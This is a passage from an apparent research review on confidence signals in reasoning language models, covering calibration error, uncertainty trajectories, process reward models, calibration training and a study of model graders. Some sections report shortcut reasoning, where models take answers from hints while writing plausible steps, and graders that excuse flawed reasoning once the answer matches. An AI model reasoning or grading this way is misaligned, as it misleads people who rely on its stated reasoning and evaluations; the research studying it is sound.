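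To find out whether the phrases cause confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five that raised it most. This reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, in six of the seven models and made no difference in the seventh. They then told the models to use the phrases, and report that this made them more overconfident, as expected. But their figures show that the calibration error also fell in five of the seven models. Both instructions change the whole trace, and often the accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence that the phrases themselves affect confidence.

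Openly doubtful wording in a model's reasoning can indicate that its answer is wrong. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) counted confident expressions, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", in the reasoning of four models working on competition mathematics. When confident expressions were more common, the answer was right 80 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but it was always wrong when uncertain expressions were more common.

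That perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because at least 97 per cent of each model's wrong answers in the researchers' main tests came from responses that hit a length limit. The uncertain wording may mostly have identified models that were stuck and never finished, which is easier than spotting a mistake in a completed argument. Zhang and colleagues could also predict success with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They warn that this signal may partly reflect the question's difficulty. The uncertain wording could too, so a model that writes "I might be wrong" may be responding to a hard problem and not to a flaw it has found in its work.

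### Confidence after a trace reaches its conclusion

The token probabilities that Ozaki and colleagues used as confidence predicted accuracy poorly even before they changed the models' wording, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) offers an explanation based on models that answer questions about images. As a trace approaches a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the text already written, so the probability of the answer's tokens rises whether the conclusion is right or wrong. In one example, a model became more confident in a length of 3 inches as it reasoned, although the right answer was 2. On average, confidence rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended in a right or a wrong answer.

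The mathematics makes the problem clearer. A model's overall chance of giving an answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's traces conclude that an object is 3 inches long and 40 per cent that it is 2 inches. After either conclusion, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. A single trace shows 99 per cent confidence, but the model's overall chance of answering "3" is only about 60 per cent. Sampling several traces and counting how often the answers agree would reveal the difference.

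Welch and colleagues compared these signals by how fast the error rate falls when the least confident answers are discarded. A score of 0 means that the order is no better than random, and 1 means that it is perfect. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, answering mathematical questions about images, the scores were:

| | No written reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
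|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |

Reasoning made the model more accurate and its token probabilities less informative. Agreement between reasoning traces became more informative, as it did on two of the other three sets of questions. The exception was a pet-breed recognition test, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy and all the signals became worse. Agreement has the same weakness as output consistency, in that a model can make the same mistake in nine traces out of ten.

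A masking experiment indicates that much of the misplaced confidence comes from having the answer in the text. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 traces that mentioned the model's final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. An invalid argument that ends "so it is 3 inches" can make "3" as predictable as a valid argument does, so a high token probability after a trace is not evidence that the reasoning was sound.

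Longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure that Welch and colleagues tried, so the length of the trace doesn't explain the rise. Ozaki and colleagues report that length had no effect on their models' confidence. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

A model can also grow more certain about whether it is able to solve a problem. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems, then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" They scored its reply as

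J = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

As the model saw more of its solution, J moved towards 1 on some problems and towards 0 on others. J also predicted the model's final yes or no more accurately. This is evidence that the model grew more certain, but the test didn't check J against whether the solutions were correct, so it can't show that the certainty was justified.

### Apparent moments of insight

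Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and change direction, which can look like sudden insight. To see whether these changes help, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, 2026) trained three small models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces. They then used GPT-4o to label the traces in which the model switched approaches.

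Changes of approach were rare in mathematics, and traces that contained them were less accurate:

| Model | Traces with a change | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28% | 46% |

This doesn't show that changing approach makes a model less accurate, because models may change approach mainly on problems they are likely to get wrong anyway. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem and for how randomly the model chose its tokens, the difference for the smallest model shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. Even on a single problem, a model may be more likely to change approach when its first attempt is going badly. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a change of approach were right more often (20 per cent against 10 per cent), but the difference was no longer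 statistically significant after the same adjustment.

They also looked for insight, counting a change of approach only if the model had failed on the problem at every earlier stage of training, had rarely changed approach on it before, and did better in traces with a change than in its traces overall. Just 1.8 per cent of samples met these conditions.

Prompting a model to reconsider was more useful. The researchers ran each problem again with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32 to 41 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gains were larger where the model had been more uncertain, as shown by more spread-out token probabilities, so uncertainty could help identify when a second attempt was worthwhile.

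These changes of approach are only loosely comparable to the aha moments that Danek and Wiley studied, which came with a solution. In a trace, "wait" usually marks where the model drops an idea, and it may not have a better one yet. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro didn't ask the models how confident they were before and after a change, so their results are only about accuracy.

### When a model learns new facts

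Developers often fine-tune a model to add knowledge. The model's judgment of what it knows should change too, and Fu and colleagues tested whether it does. They use *feeling of knowing*, a term from memory research, to mean a model's judgment of whether it can answer a question before it tries.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models on facts, then trained the updated models to judge whether they could answer a question. The AUROC columns show how well their judgments separated questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

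| Model | Accuracy before and after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after training on judgments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
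| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All seven models could answer more questions after learning the facts, but six became less accurate at judging whether they could answer a question. Some models underestimated their ability, and the larger Qwen models tended to report that they could answer questions they got wrong. One possible reason is that a model's judgment depends partly on how obscure a question looks, which doesn't change when the model learns the answer.

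Output consistency can also have this problem, even though it comes from the model's current answers. In a larger experiment, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and measured several signals afterwards. Agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.57. On the training questions, the AUROC of the answer's token probability fell from 0.72 to 0.59. Fu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the probabilities, so that a value which used to indicate knowledge no longer does. This particular update also damaged the model's other knowledge, lowering its accuracy on new questions from 67 to 55 per cent.

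Fu and colleagues then developed a gentler way of adding facts, with a separate set of adjustable weights for the judgment. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when they retrained the judgment each time. When they stopped retraining it after the first round, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754.

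## Confidence measured step by step through the reasoning

Researchers can measure a model's confidence before it starts reasoning, at any point during the reasoning, and after it answers. They have mostly built the measurements taken during reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be right. A signal can do that without reflecting whether any step is valid, so measuring confidence at a particular step does not necessarily measure process confidence.

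### Three targets for a step's score

Suppose 12 boxes hold 15 pencils each, 30 of the pencils are broken, and a model has to work out how many are usable. It makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, 150. The chances in the third column are invented.

| Step | Valid, given the text before it? | Chance of ending with the right answer | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The total is 12 × 15. | Yes | 0.95 | Right |
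| 2. 12 × 15 = 170. | No | 0.50 | Right |
| 3. 170 − 30 = 140. | Yes | 0.40 | Right |
| 4. Check: 12 × 15 = 120 + 60 = 180, so 170 was wrong. | Yes | 0.97 | Right |
| 5. 180 − 30 = 150. | Yes | 0.99 | Right |

A score for the validity of each step should drop only at step 2. A score for the chance of reaching the right answer should still be low at step 3, even though the subtraction is valid, because the model hasn't yet corrected its mistake. If researchers train a score on the correctness of the finished answer, its target is the same at every step, so step 2 counts as no worse than step 4.

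Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, call the chance in the third column the *continuation value*. To estimate it, they have the model finish the trace several times from the same point and count how often it gets the right answer. If four of eight continuations from step 2 reach 150, the estimate is 0.5.

Validity and continuation value are easy to confuse, partly because models that estimate either one are called *process reward models*. These models score reasoning steps, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some estimate whether a step is correct and others estimate the chance of eventual success. Developers often use continuations to label steps as correct or incorrect, and *SCAN* (2025) warns that such labels depend on how capable the model that finishes the trace is. A common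 rule counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations that each have a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), so the rule would usually approve a step after which the model fails 90 per cent of the time. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, the rule would reject every valid step.

Researchers also disagree about how to label reasoning after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts every partial trace that contains an error as wrong, so the pencil trace would be wrong from step 2 onwards. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts step 3 as wrong because it builds on the mistake, but steps 4 and 5 as right because they correct it.

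### Uncertainty profiles

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty at every token of a trace in three ways. The first measure is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. It is highest when p is 0.5. The second is the entropy of all the possible next tokens, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A token with a probability of 0.9 always scores 0.09 on the first measure, but its entropy is 0.33 if a single alternative has the other 0.1 and 1.02 if a thousand alternatives share it equally. The third measure is how strongly p would respond to small changes in the model's weights. A low value suggests the training data supports the token well.

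They calculated each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which produced six curves per trace. The *uncertainty profile* describes each curve with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and how well that line fits. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

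On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it was 0.799 for the largest model but only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the smaller ones. The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, but a small model's solution to a grade-school problem can be nearly finished by then, so this may not be much of an early warning. Early uncertainty may also reflect how hard the question is, like the early signal in *Stop Before You Fail*.

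On the first two measures, traces that led to wrong answers were generally more uncertain throughout. On the third, the steps leading to wrong answers seemed less well supported by the training data than those leading to right ones, but the wrong answers themselves seemed better supported than the right ones. A model may sometimes reach a familiar answer through uncertain reasoning.

In one pair of traces, a Qwen model had to say how much more likely one result with a die was than another. Both times, it correctly calculated the chances as 50 and 25 per cent. In one trace it took the difference and gave the expected answer, 25 per cent, and in the other it took the ratio and answered 200 per cent. When it settled on the ratio, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But uncertainty also peaked in the correct trace when the model settled on the difference,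 and the incorrect trace had many earlier peaks. These peaks may mark points where the model could have gone either way, which doesn't necessarily mean it made a mistake there.

### Confidence trajectories

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a single curve. At each position i in the trace, they took the 20 most probable next tokens and calculated

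cᵢ = −(1/20) Σ log Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most probable token. The value is high when the model is confident, because a strong favourite leaves very little probability for the others, and the logarithms of tiny probabilities are large negative numbers. With two tokens instead of 20, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31.

The sequence of these values is the *confidence trajectory*. A small neural network learned to predict whether the answer was right from up to the last 2,048 values, without access to the question, the reasoning or the answer. On all three main sets of questions, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than an average of the same values did. Stretches of 64 tokens were generally more informative nearer the end of the trace.

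Weighting votes among 128 traces per question by the network's scores raised accuracy only slightly over a simple majority vote, from 93.3 to 94.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 81.7 to 82.4 per cent on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On ReClor, a harder test of logical reading with tempting wrong options, the scores were only modestly better than guessing for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but much more informative for one with 7 billion.

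An invalid step can occur anywhere, so a signal that is strongest near the end looks more like a forecast of the answer than a check on each step. The training labels also favour a forecast, because both studies labelled each trace only by its final answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) labels traces the same way and acknowledges that this is a poor match for early steps. In the physics data from Yeadon and colleagues, about one in six solutions with a right answer contained errors that labels of this kind would hide.

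### What final-answer labels leave out

Subhnil and colleagues tested how such a signal behaves across different kinds of failure. They trained a probe on the hidden states of two Qwen3 models to predict whether the final answer would be right, then sorted the wrong traces by continuation value. In some traces, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In others, the reasoning went well until one step after which the model almost never recovered. In still others, the model could have reached the right answer from every point tested.

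At the end of the trace, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model estimated at least a 50 per cent chance of success for 81 per cent of the traces that a single step had ruined, compared with 47 per cent of those that were still recoverable. So it was worst at identifying likely failure when a single step had ruined the trace or when the model could never solve the problem. Much of the gap reflected other differences between the traces, such as length and difficulty. Adjusting for these reduced it to 12.5 percentage points, and the adjusted gap for the 4-billion-parameter model was only 3.7 points.

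A second probe, trained on continuation values for the wrong traces, used the same hidden states but tended to rank the traces in the opposite order. The first probe scored a ruined trace above a recoverable one 76 per cent of the time, and the second did so 40 per cent of the time. The probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, the same hidden states can evidently yield quite different "confidence" scores. Neither score measures validity, because a valid step can ruin a trace by leading to a dead end.

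### When confidence in the answer arrives

When a model becomes confident may be more informative about its process than how confident it gets. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked how probable a model's final answer was after each sentence of its reasoning. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model usually settled on its answer 43 to 68 per cent of the way through its reasoning, while one of Google's Gemma models often did so after 13 to 23 per cent.

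Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used the timing of a model's rise in confidence to look for *shortcut reasoning*, in which the model takes its answer from a hint or loophole and writes plausible steps anyway. They removed the hint and counted the original reasoning as a shortcut if the model then got the question wrong. Confidence in the answer tended to be high from early on in shortcut traces, and to rise more gradually when the model didn't need the hint.

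Unlike the profiles and trajectories, this signal was tested against a fact about the process. In the experiments with hints, high confidence in the answer was a sign of a *worse* process. Correctness can't explain the difference between the two groups of traces, because both ended in right answers. Difficulty can't easily explain it either, because the questions that the model could answer unaided were presumably easier, which should have made it confident sooner.

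The signal indicates only whether the model needed its written steps, which could be valid even if it didn't. The cutoff for an early commitment must also depend on the model, because the commitment point varies so much. The signal is a cue for an outside observer; when the researchers asked the models themselves how likely their answers were to pass, the replies did not reliably reveal shortcuts.

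### Scoring individual steps

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested whether a model's internal measures can distinguish right steps from wrong ones. They split each solution into steps and scored every step with six measures. Four came from token probabilities and two from how the hidden states changed from layer to layer. The AUROCs for entropy, one of the better measures, were:

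| | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | University-level problems (MinervaMATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.574 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.717 | 0.554 | 0.537 |

The measure carried some information about easy problems but was close to guessing on the hardest ones, where a warning would be most useful.

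The step labels came from a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rather than people. This makes the figures hard to interpret, because such models can approve bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. To check the labels, Ma and colleagues ranked the six measures in two ways, by the step labels and by how often each measure picked a right answer from several attempts. The two rankings agreed on the best measure in only one of nine comparisons, while chance would produce agreement in about one in six. The second ranking depends only on whether answers are right, so better agreement would not have shown that the labels measured whether the reasoning was valid.

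Ma and colleagues then adjusted each step's score by adding the scores of later steps, with less weight on more distant ones:

Qᵢ = sᵢ + γQᵢ₊₁

Here sᵢ is the step's own score and γ is a discount of at most 1. They then rescaled the scores in each solution to add up to 1. This raised the AUROC in 37 of 54 comparisons, and for entropy in Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.606 to 0.719 on the easiest problems. But the adjusted score depends on what happens after the step, so it resembles a continuation value more than a judgment of the step. The rescaling also gives steps in longer solutions lower scores on average. If longer solutions contain more errors, the AUROC could rise even if the method is no better at detecting errors.

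A model can give high token probabilities to a flawed step, or low ones to a correct step because it is unusual, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*. They instead score a step by how closely it resembles steps in other solutions that reached the right answer. Models that received these scores corrected their mistakes up to 13.5 per cent more often than when they received feedback only on the answer. However, the method will tend to give low scores to valid but original steps and high scores to flawed steps that many successful solutions share.

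Other researchers have trained or prompted models to judge steps directly. *ReProbe* (2025) trains probes on a model's internal states to predict whether each step is correct, using labels from another language model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a separate judge model to assess whether each step is correct. With 100 labelled examples, the judge's calibration error fell from 0.073 to 0.011. Low calibration error alone is a weak result, because a judge could achieve it by giving every step the same score.

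*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) comes closest to separating the targets. It trains a scoring model to give each step one score for correctness and another for the chance of eventual success. At step 3 of the pencil trace, the first score could be high and the second low. But the scorer is a separate model, so even accurate scores wouldn't show that the model doing the reasoning has two such signals.

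### Training confidence in the final answer

Developers can also train a model to report better confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after reasoning, and trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 80 per cent confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64.

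If the true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore does best by stating the true chance, and answers that are more likely to be right earn more. If they didn't earn more, a model might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, since it could be perfectly calibrated about them.

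HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On it, the calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 per cent). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

This reward trains only result confidence. Someone who adds up the sides of the square room and gets 16 would earn the most by claiming to be 100 per cent sure. A model may still learn to look for flaws in its work, because flaws usually predict wrong answers. But when a flawed argument leads to a clearly right answer, the model earns more by ignoring the flaw.

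### Confidence before and during reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target each time. The first target is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second is whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other two. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared distance between each stated confidence and its target. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5 per cent lower than with the best single-confidence method.

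The two numbers can diverge, since a model may become less confident as it works, but both are estimates of whether an answer will be right. A fall in confidence might mean that the model detected a flaw in its reasoning, or only that the problem was harder than it first appeared.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, train confidence during the reasoning. They cut a trace off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often it is right. A probe on the hidden state learns to predict this figure. The model then earns a reward for its final answer plus a multiple of the *confidence margin*:

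margin = average probe confidence at points where at least half the answers are right − average at the other points

If the probe gives 0.8 and 0.7 at two good points and 0.4 and 0.3 at two bad ones, the margin is the difference between the averages, 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. The reward encourages reasoning in which the probe scores good points higher than bad ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.8 to 47.9 per cent, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.095 to 0.108. The margin reward kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy across the tests and reduced the calibration error. On the 2024 and 2025 competitions, it beat the other calibration methods on both accuracy and calibration.

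Although the paper calls this process supervision, the target still depends on whether the answer is right. The target also differs slightly from the continuation value, because the model has to stop reasoning and answer. After step 3 of the pencil trace, it would presumably answer 140, so the target would be close to zero and a valid subtraction would count as a bad point, even if the model would have caught its mistake with more time.

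### Self-training on confidence in the reasoning

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, are unusual in asking the model about its reasoning and its answer separately. In their example, the model must choose the temperature of water whose molecules have formed a rigid lattice, from 0, 32, 100 and 212 °C. One solution correctly says that the water is frozen, then rules out the last three options because they are all boiling points. It reaches the right answer, 0 °C, even though 32 °C isn't a boiling point. A method that rewards solutions only for reaching the most common answer would favour this one as much as a sound one.

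Their method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether the reasoning is correct and takes the probability it gives to "true". It does the same for the answer, given the reasoning, and multiplies the two:

score = P(true) for the reasoning × P(true) for the answer

The model then learns, without any outside labels, to prefer its higher-scoring solutions. Such a product scores a lucky answer very differently from the way confidence in the result alone does. The student with the cubic equation, whose working was probably incomplete, would score about 0.10 × 0.95, or roughly 0.1, despite having good reason to trust the answer.

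This is the only one of these training objectives that includes process confidence, but the model's reply about its reasoning may not measure soundness. The model can see the problem and may approve any reasoning that leads towards an answer it believes, as people do with syllogisms. In a preliminary test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Jang and colleagues ranked solutions by the combined score or by how often the same answer came up. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged the reasoning correct more often in solutions ranked high by the combined score than in those ranked high by answer frequency. But the two rankings differ in method as well as target, since one asks the model for a verdict and the other counts matching answers. The combined score also includes confidence in the answer, so the test can't isolate what the question about the reasoning contributed.

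Training on the combined score raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GPQA questions from 32.4 to 35.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 30.6 to 37.5 per cent. Training on answer agreement alone raised them less, to 33.7 and 34.3 per cent. The combined score had no such advantage on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, where Llama scored 24.6 per cent with it and 25.1 per cent with answer agreement alone, and Qwen scored 49.6 per cent with either method.

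## Whether models can see bad reasoning behind a right answer

Jang and colleagues' training score works only if a model asked about its reasoning judges the reasoning and not just the answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, first published in June 2026 and later extended, Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else. They asked models to grade solutions with right answers but bad reasoning, all of which would pass if the grader checked only the answer. An example would be adding up the four sides of the square room and getting 16.

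Models also produce such solutions without being asked. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small models and found that 50 to 69 per cent of their right answers, depending on the model, had reasoning that scored below the paper's cutoff for soundness. The figure was about 16 per cent in the physics data from Yeadon and colleagues, who used different models and a different standard.

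### How the flawed solutions were built

Sun and colleagues started from mathematics problems with correct worked solutions. They took these from GSM8K, from a set of competition problems called MATH, and from ProcessBench, a newer test of finding errors in solutions. They then made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer, and checked them by hand. There were four kinds of flaw:

- **Missing premises (258).** They deleted a fact from the question, so that the problem can't be solved and the solution relies on a number that appears from nowhere.
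- **Missing reasoning (228).** They removed an essential step from the solution.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** They put the steps in a random order.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** They had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

In one problem, Jake has a 52-hour show to watch. He watches for half a day on Monday, 4 hours on Tuesday and a quarter of a day on Wednesday, and on Thursday he watches for half his total so far. How long must he watch on Friday to finish? The shuffled solution, slightly shortened, goes:

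1. Monday to Thursday: 22 + 11 = 33 hours.
2. Friday: 52 − 33 = 19 hours.
3. Monday to Wednesday: 12 + 4 + 6 = 22 hours.
4. Monday: 24 ÷ 2 = 12 hours.
5. Thursday: 22 ÷ 2 = 11 hours.
6. Wednesday: 24 ÷ 4 = 6 hours.

Every line is true and 19 is the right answer, but line 1 uses totals that the solution only works out later.

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. In a solution with missing reasoning, the calculation that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop is followed directly by the conclusion that he travelled 25 miles between the stops, without the step 40 − 15 = 25.

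The study also had two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contained sound solutions with right answers, and the other contained flawed solutions with wrong answers, written by Gemini 3 Flash. A grader could do well on both sets by checking only the answer, because the answer was right only when the reasoning was sound.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3. They were instructed to judge strictly by the validity of the reasoning and were given six marked examples. Sun and colleagues counted a mark as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

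### How models and people graded them

The extended study covers nine models: OpenAI's GPT o1, GPT 5, GPT 5.4 and GPT 6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro; and DeepSeek R1. Several of these companies have since released newer models.

The problems were easy for the models, and each of the six in the first version of the study solved at least 94.7 per cent of them. All nine models gave full marks to more than 90 per cent of the sound solutions and to fewer than 3 per cent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They correctly marked down a smaller share of the flawed solutions with right answers, ranging from 25.2 per cent for GPT o1 to 83.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek R1 marked down 53.7 per cent, GPT 5 51.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9 per cent. Newer models were not always better, as GPT 5.4 did slightly worse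 than GPT 5 in the first version.

Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, since the models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems. Writing style doesn't seem to explain them either. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals, five of the models still marked down 89 to nearly 100 per cent of them.

In the same test, limited to grade-school problems, 195 adults in the United States each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8 per cent of the problems correctly. They marked down 80.3 per cent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5 per cent of those with right answers, a difference of about 6 percentage points. For GPT 5, the difference was more than 45 points. The solutions with wrong answers and those with right answers contain different kinds of flaw, which complicates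 the comparison, but people found both kinds almost equally easy to catch.

Sun and colleagues also point out that people outperformed most of the models on flawed solutions with right answers. Part of that advantage came from strictness, because people also marked down 17 per cent of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10 per cent for every model. On d′, which allows for strictness, people score about 1.6. GPT 5's score must lie between 1.35 and 1.87, depending on how many sound solutions it passed, and Claude Fable 5's is at least 2.28. So when the answer was right, GPT 5 may have been about as good as people at telling sound reasoning from flawed, but more lenient. Leniency can't explain why GPT 5's marks depended so much more than people's did on whether the answer was right.

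### Confirming the answer first

To find out how the models went wrong, Sun and colleagues had another model classify the graders' written reasoning. The graders often solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. GPT 5.4 recalculated every figure in the solution about Jake, wrote that "the order is not ideal", found "no real logical flaw" and gave it the full 3 marks. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution about Henry never mentions the 15 miles, but concluded that the student must have used the number "internally" and also gave full marks.

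The study's term for this is *answer confirmation bias*. A grader that can find the right answer recognizes it in the solution, then overlooks or excuses flaws in the steps. This resembles belief bias in people. The graders did not make these excuses when the answer was wrong.

This classification is only roughly reliable. It agreed with human labels on about three-quarters of 100 examples, and only a summary of the reasoning was available for some of the commercial models. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation behind its verdict.

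*C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether o4-mini could spot altered steps in a chain of reasoning. The model missed alterations more often in steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" than in steps with concrete mathematical content such as fractions and sums. It seems to do best when there is something to recalculate. Recalculating would not reveal that a solution's steps had been shuffled, because every sum would still be correct.

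### What the hidden states contain

A model that accepts a flawed solution when grading it may still represent the flaw internally. Sun and colleagues tested this in open models, including GPT-oss-20B and several sizes of Qwen3. They switched to a simpler prompt that asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the solution, before the model had written any evaluation.

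The main probe was trained only on sound solutions the model accepted and flawed ones it rejected, so the model's verdict was right in every training case. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89 per cent of new cases of this type. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe was right less than half the time.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. In the training cases, the soundness of the solution and the model's verdict always agree, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict. A probe that did this perfectly would be wrong about every flawed solution that the model accepted. The flawed solutions that the model accepted also have different kinds of flaw from those it rejected. At GPT-oss-20B's detection rates, about 42 per cent of the rejected ones would be circular, and about 77 per cent of the accepted ones would be shuffled or missing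 a step. The circular solutions have an unmistakable pompous style, which the probe could have learned to recognise without learning anything about validity in general.

A second probe, trained on all the cases, was still close to 50 per cent on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted. Sun and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can't separate the model's states for these solutions from its states for sound ones. But their own breakdown by type of flaw, added later, points the other way. Each cell gives the percentage of flawed solutions that the model rejected, followed by the percentage that a probe identified:

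| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 / 97.3 | 88.3 / 95.8 | 100.0 / 98.1 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 / 66.4 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 / 84.0 | 17.2 / 84.1 | 50.0 / 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 / 56.9 | 13.7 / 65.5 | 37.5 / 70.0 |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8 per cent of the shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0 per cent. Even if the probe caught every solution the model rejected, it must also have caught at least 61 of every 77 that the model accepted. The model's hidden states therefore distinguished most of the shuffled solutions it accepted from sound ones. An overall figure near 50 per cent could hide this if the probe did badly on the other kinds of flaw.

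The probe may still have detected something simpler than invalidity. In a shuffled solution, the line before the final answer often has nothing to do with that answer, and a probe could learn this pattern without representing whether the argument is valid. The table also covers only flawed solutions, so a probe that labelled every solution flawed would score 100 per cent.

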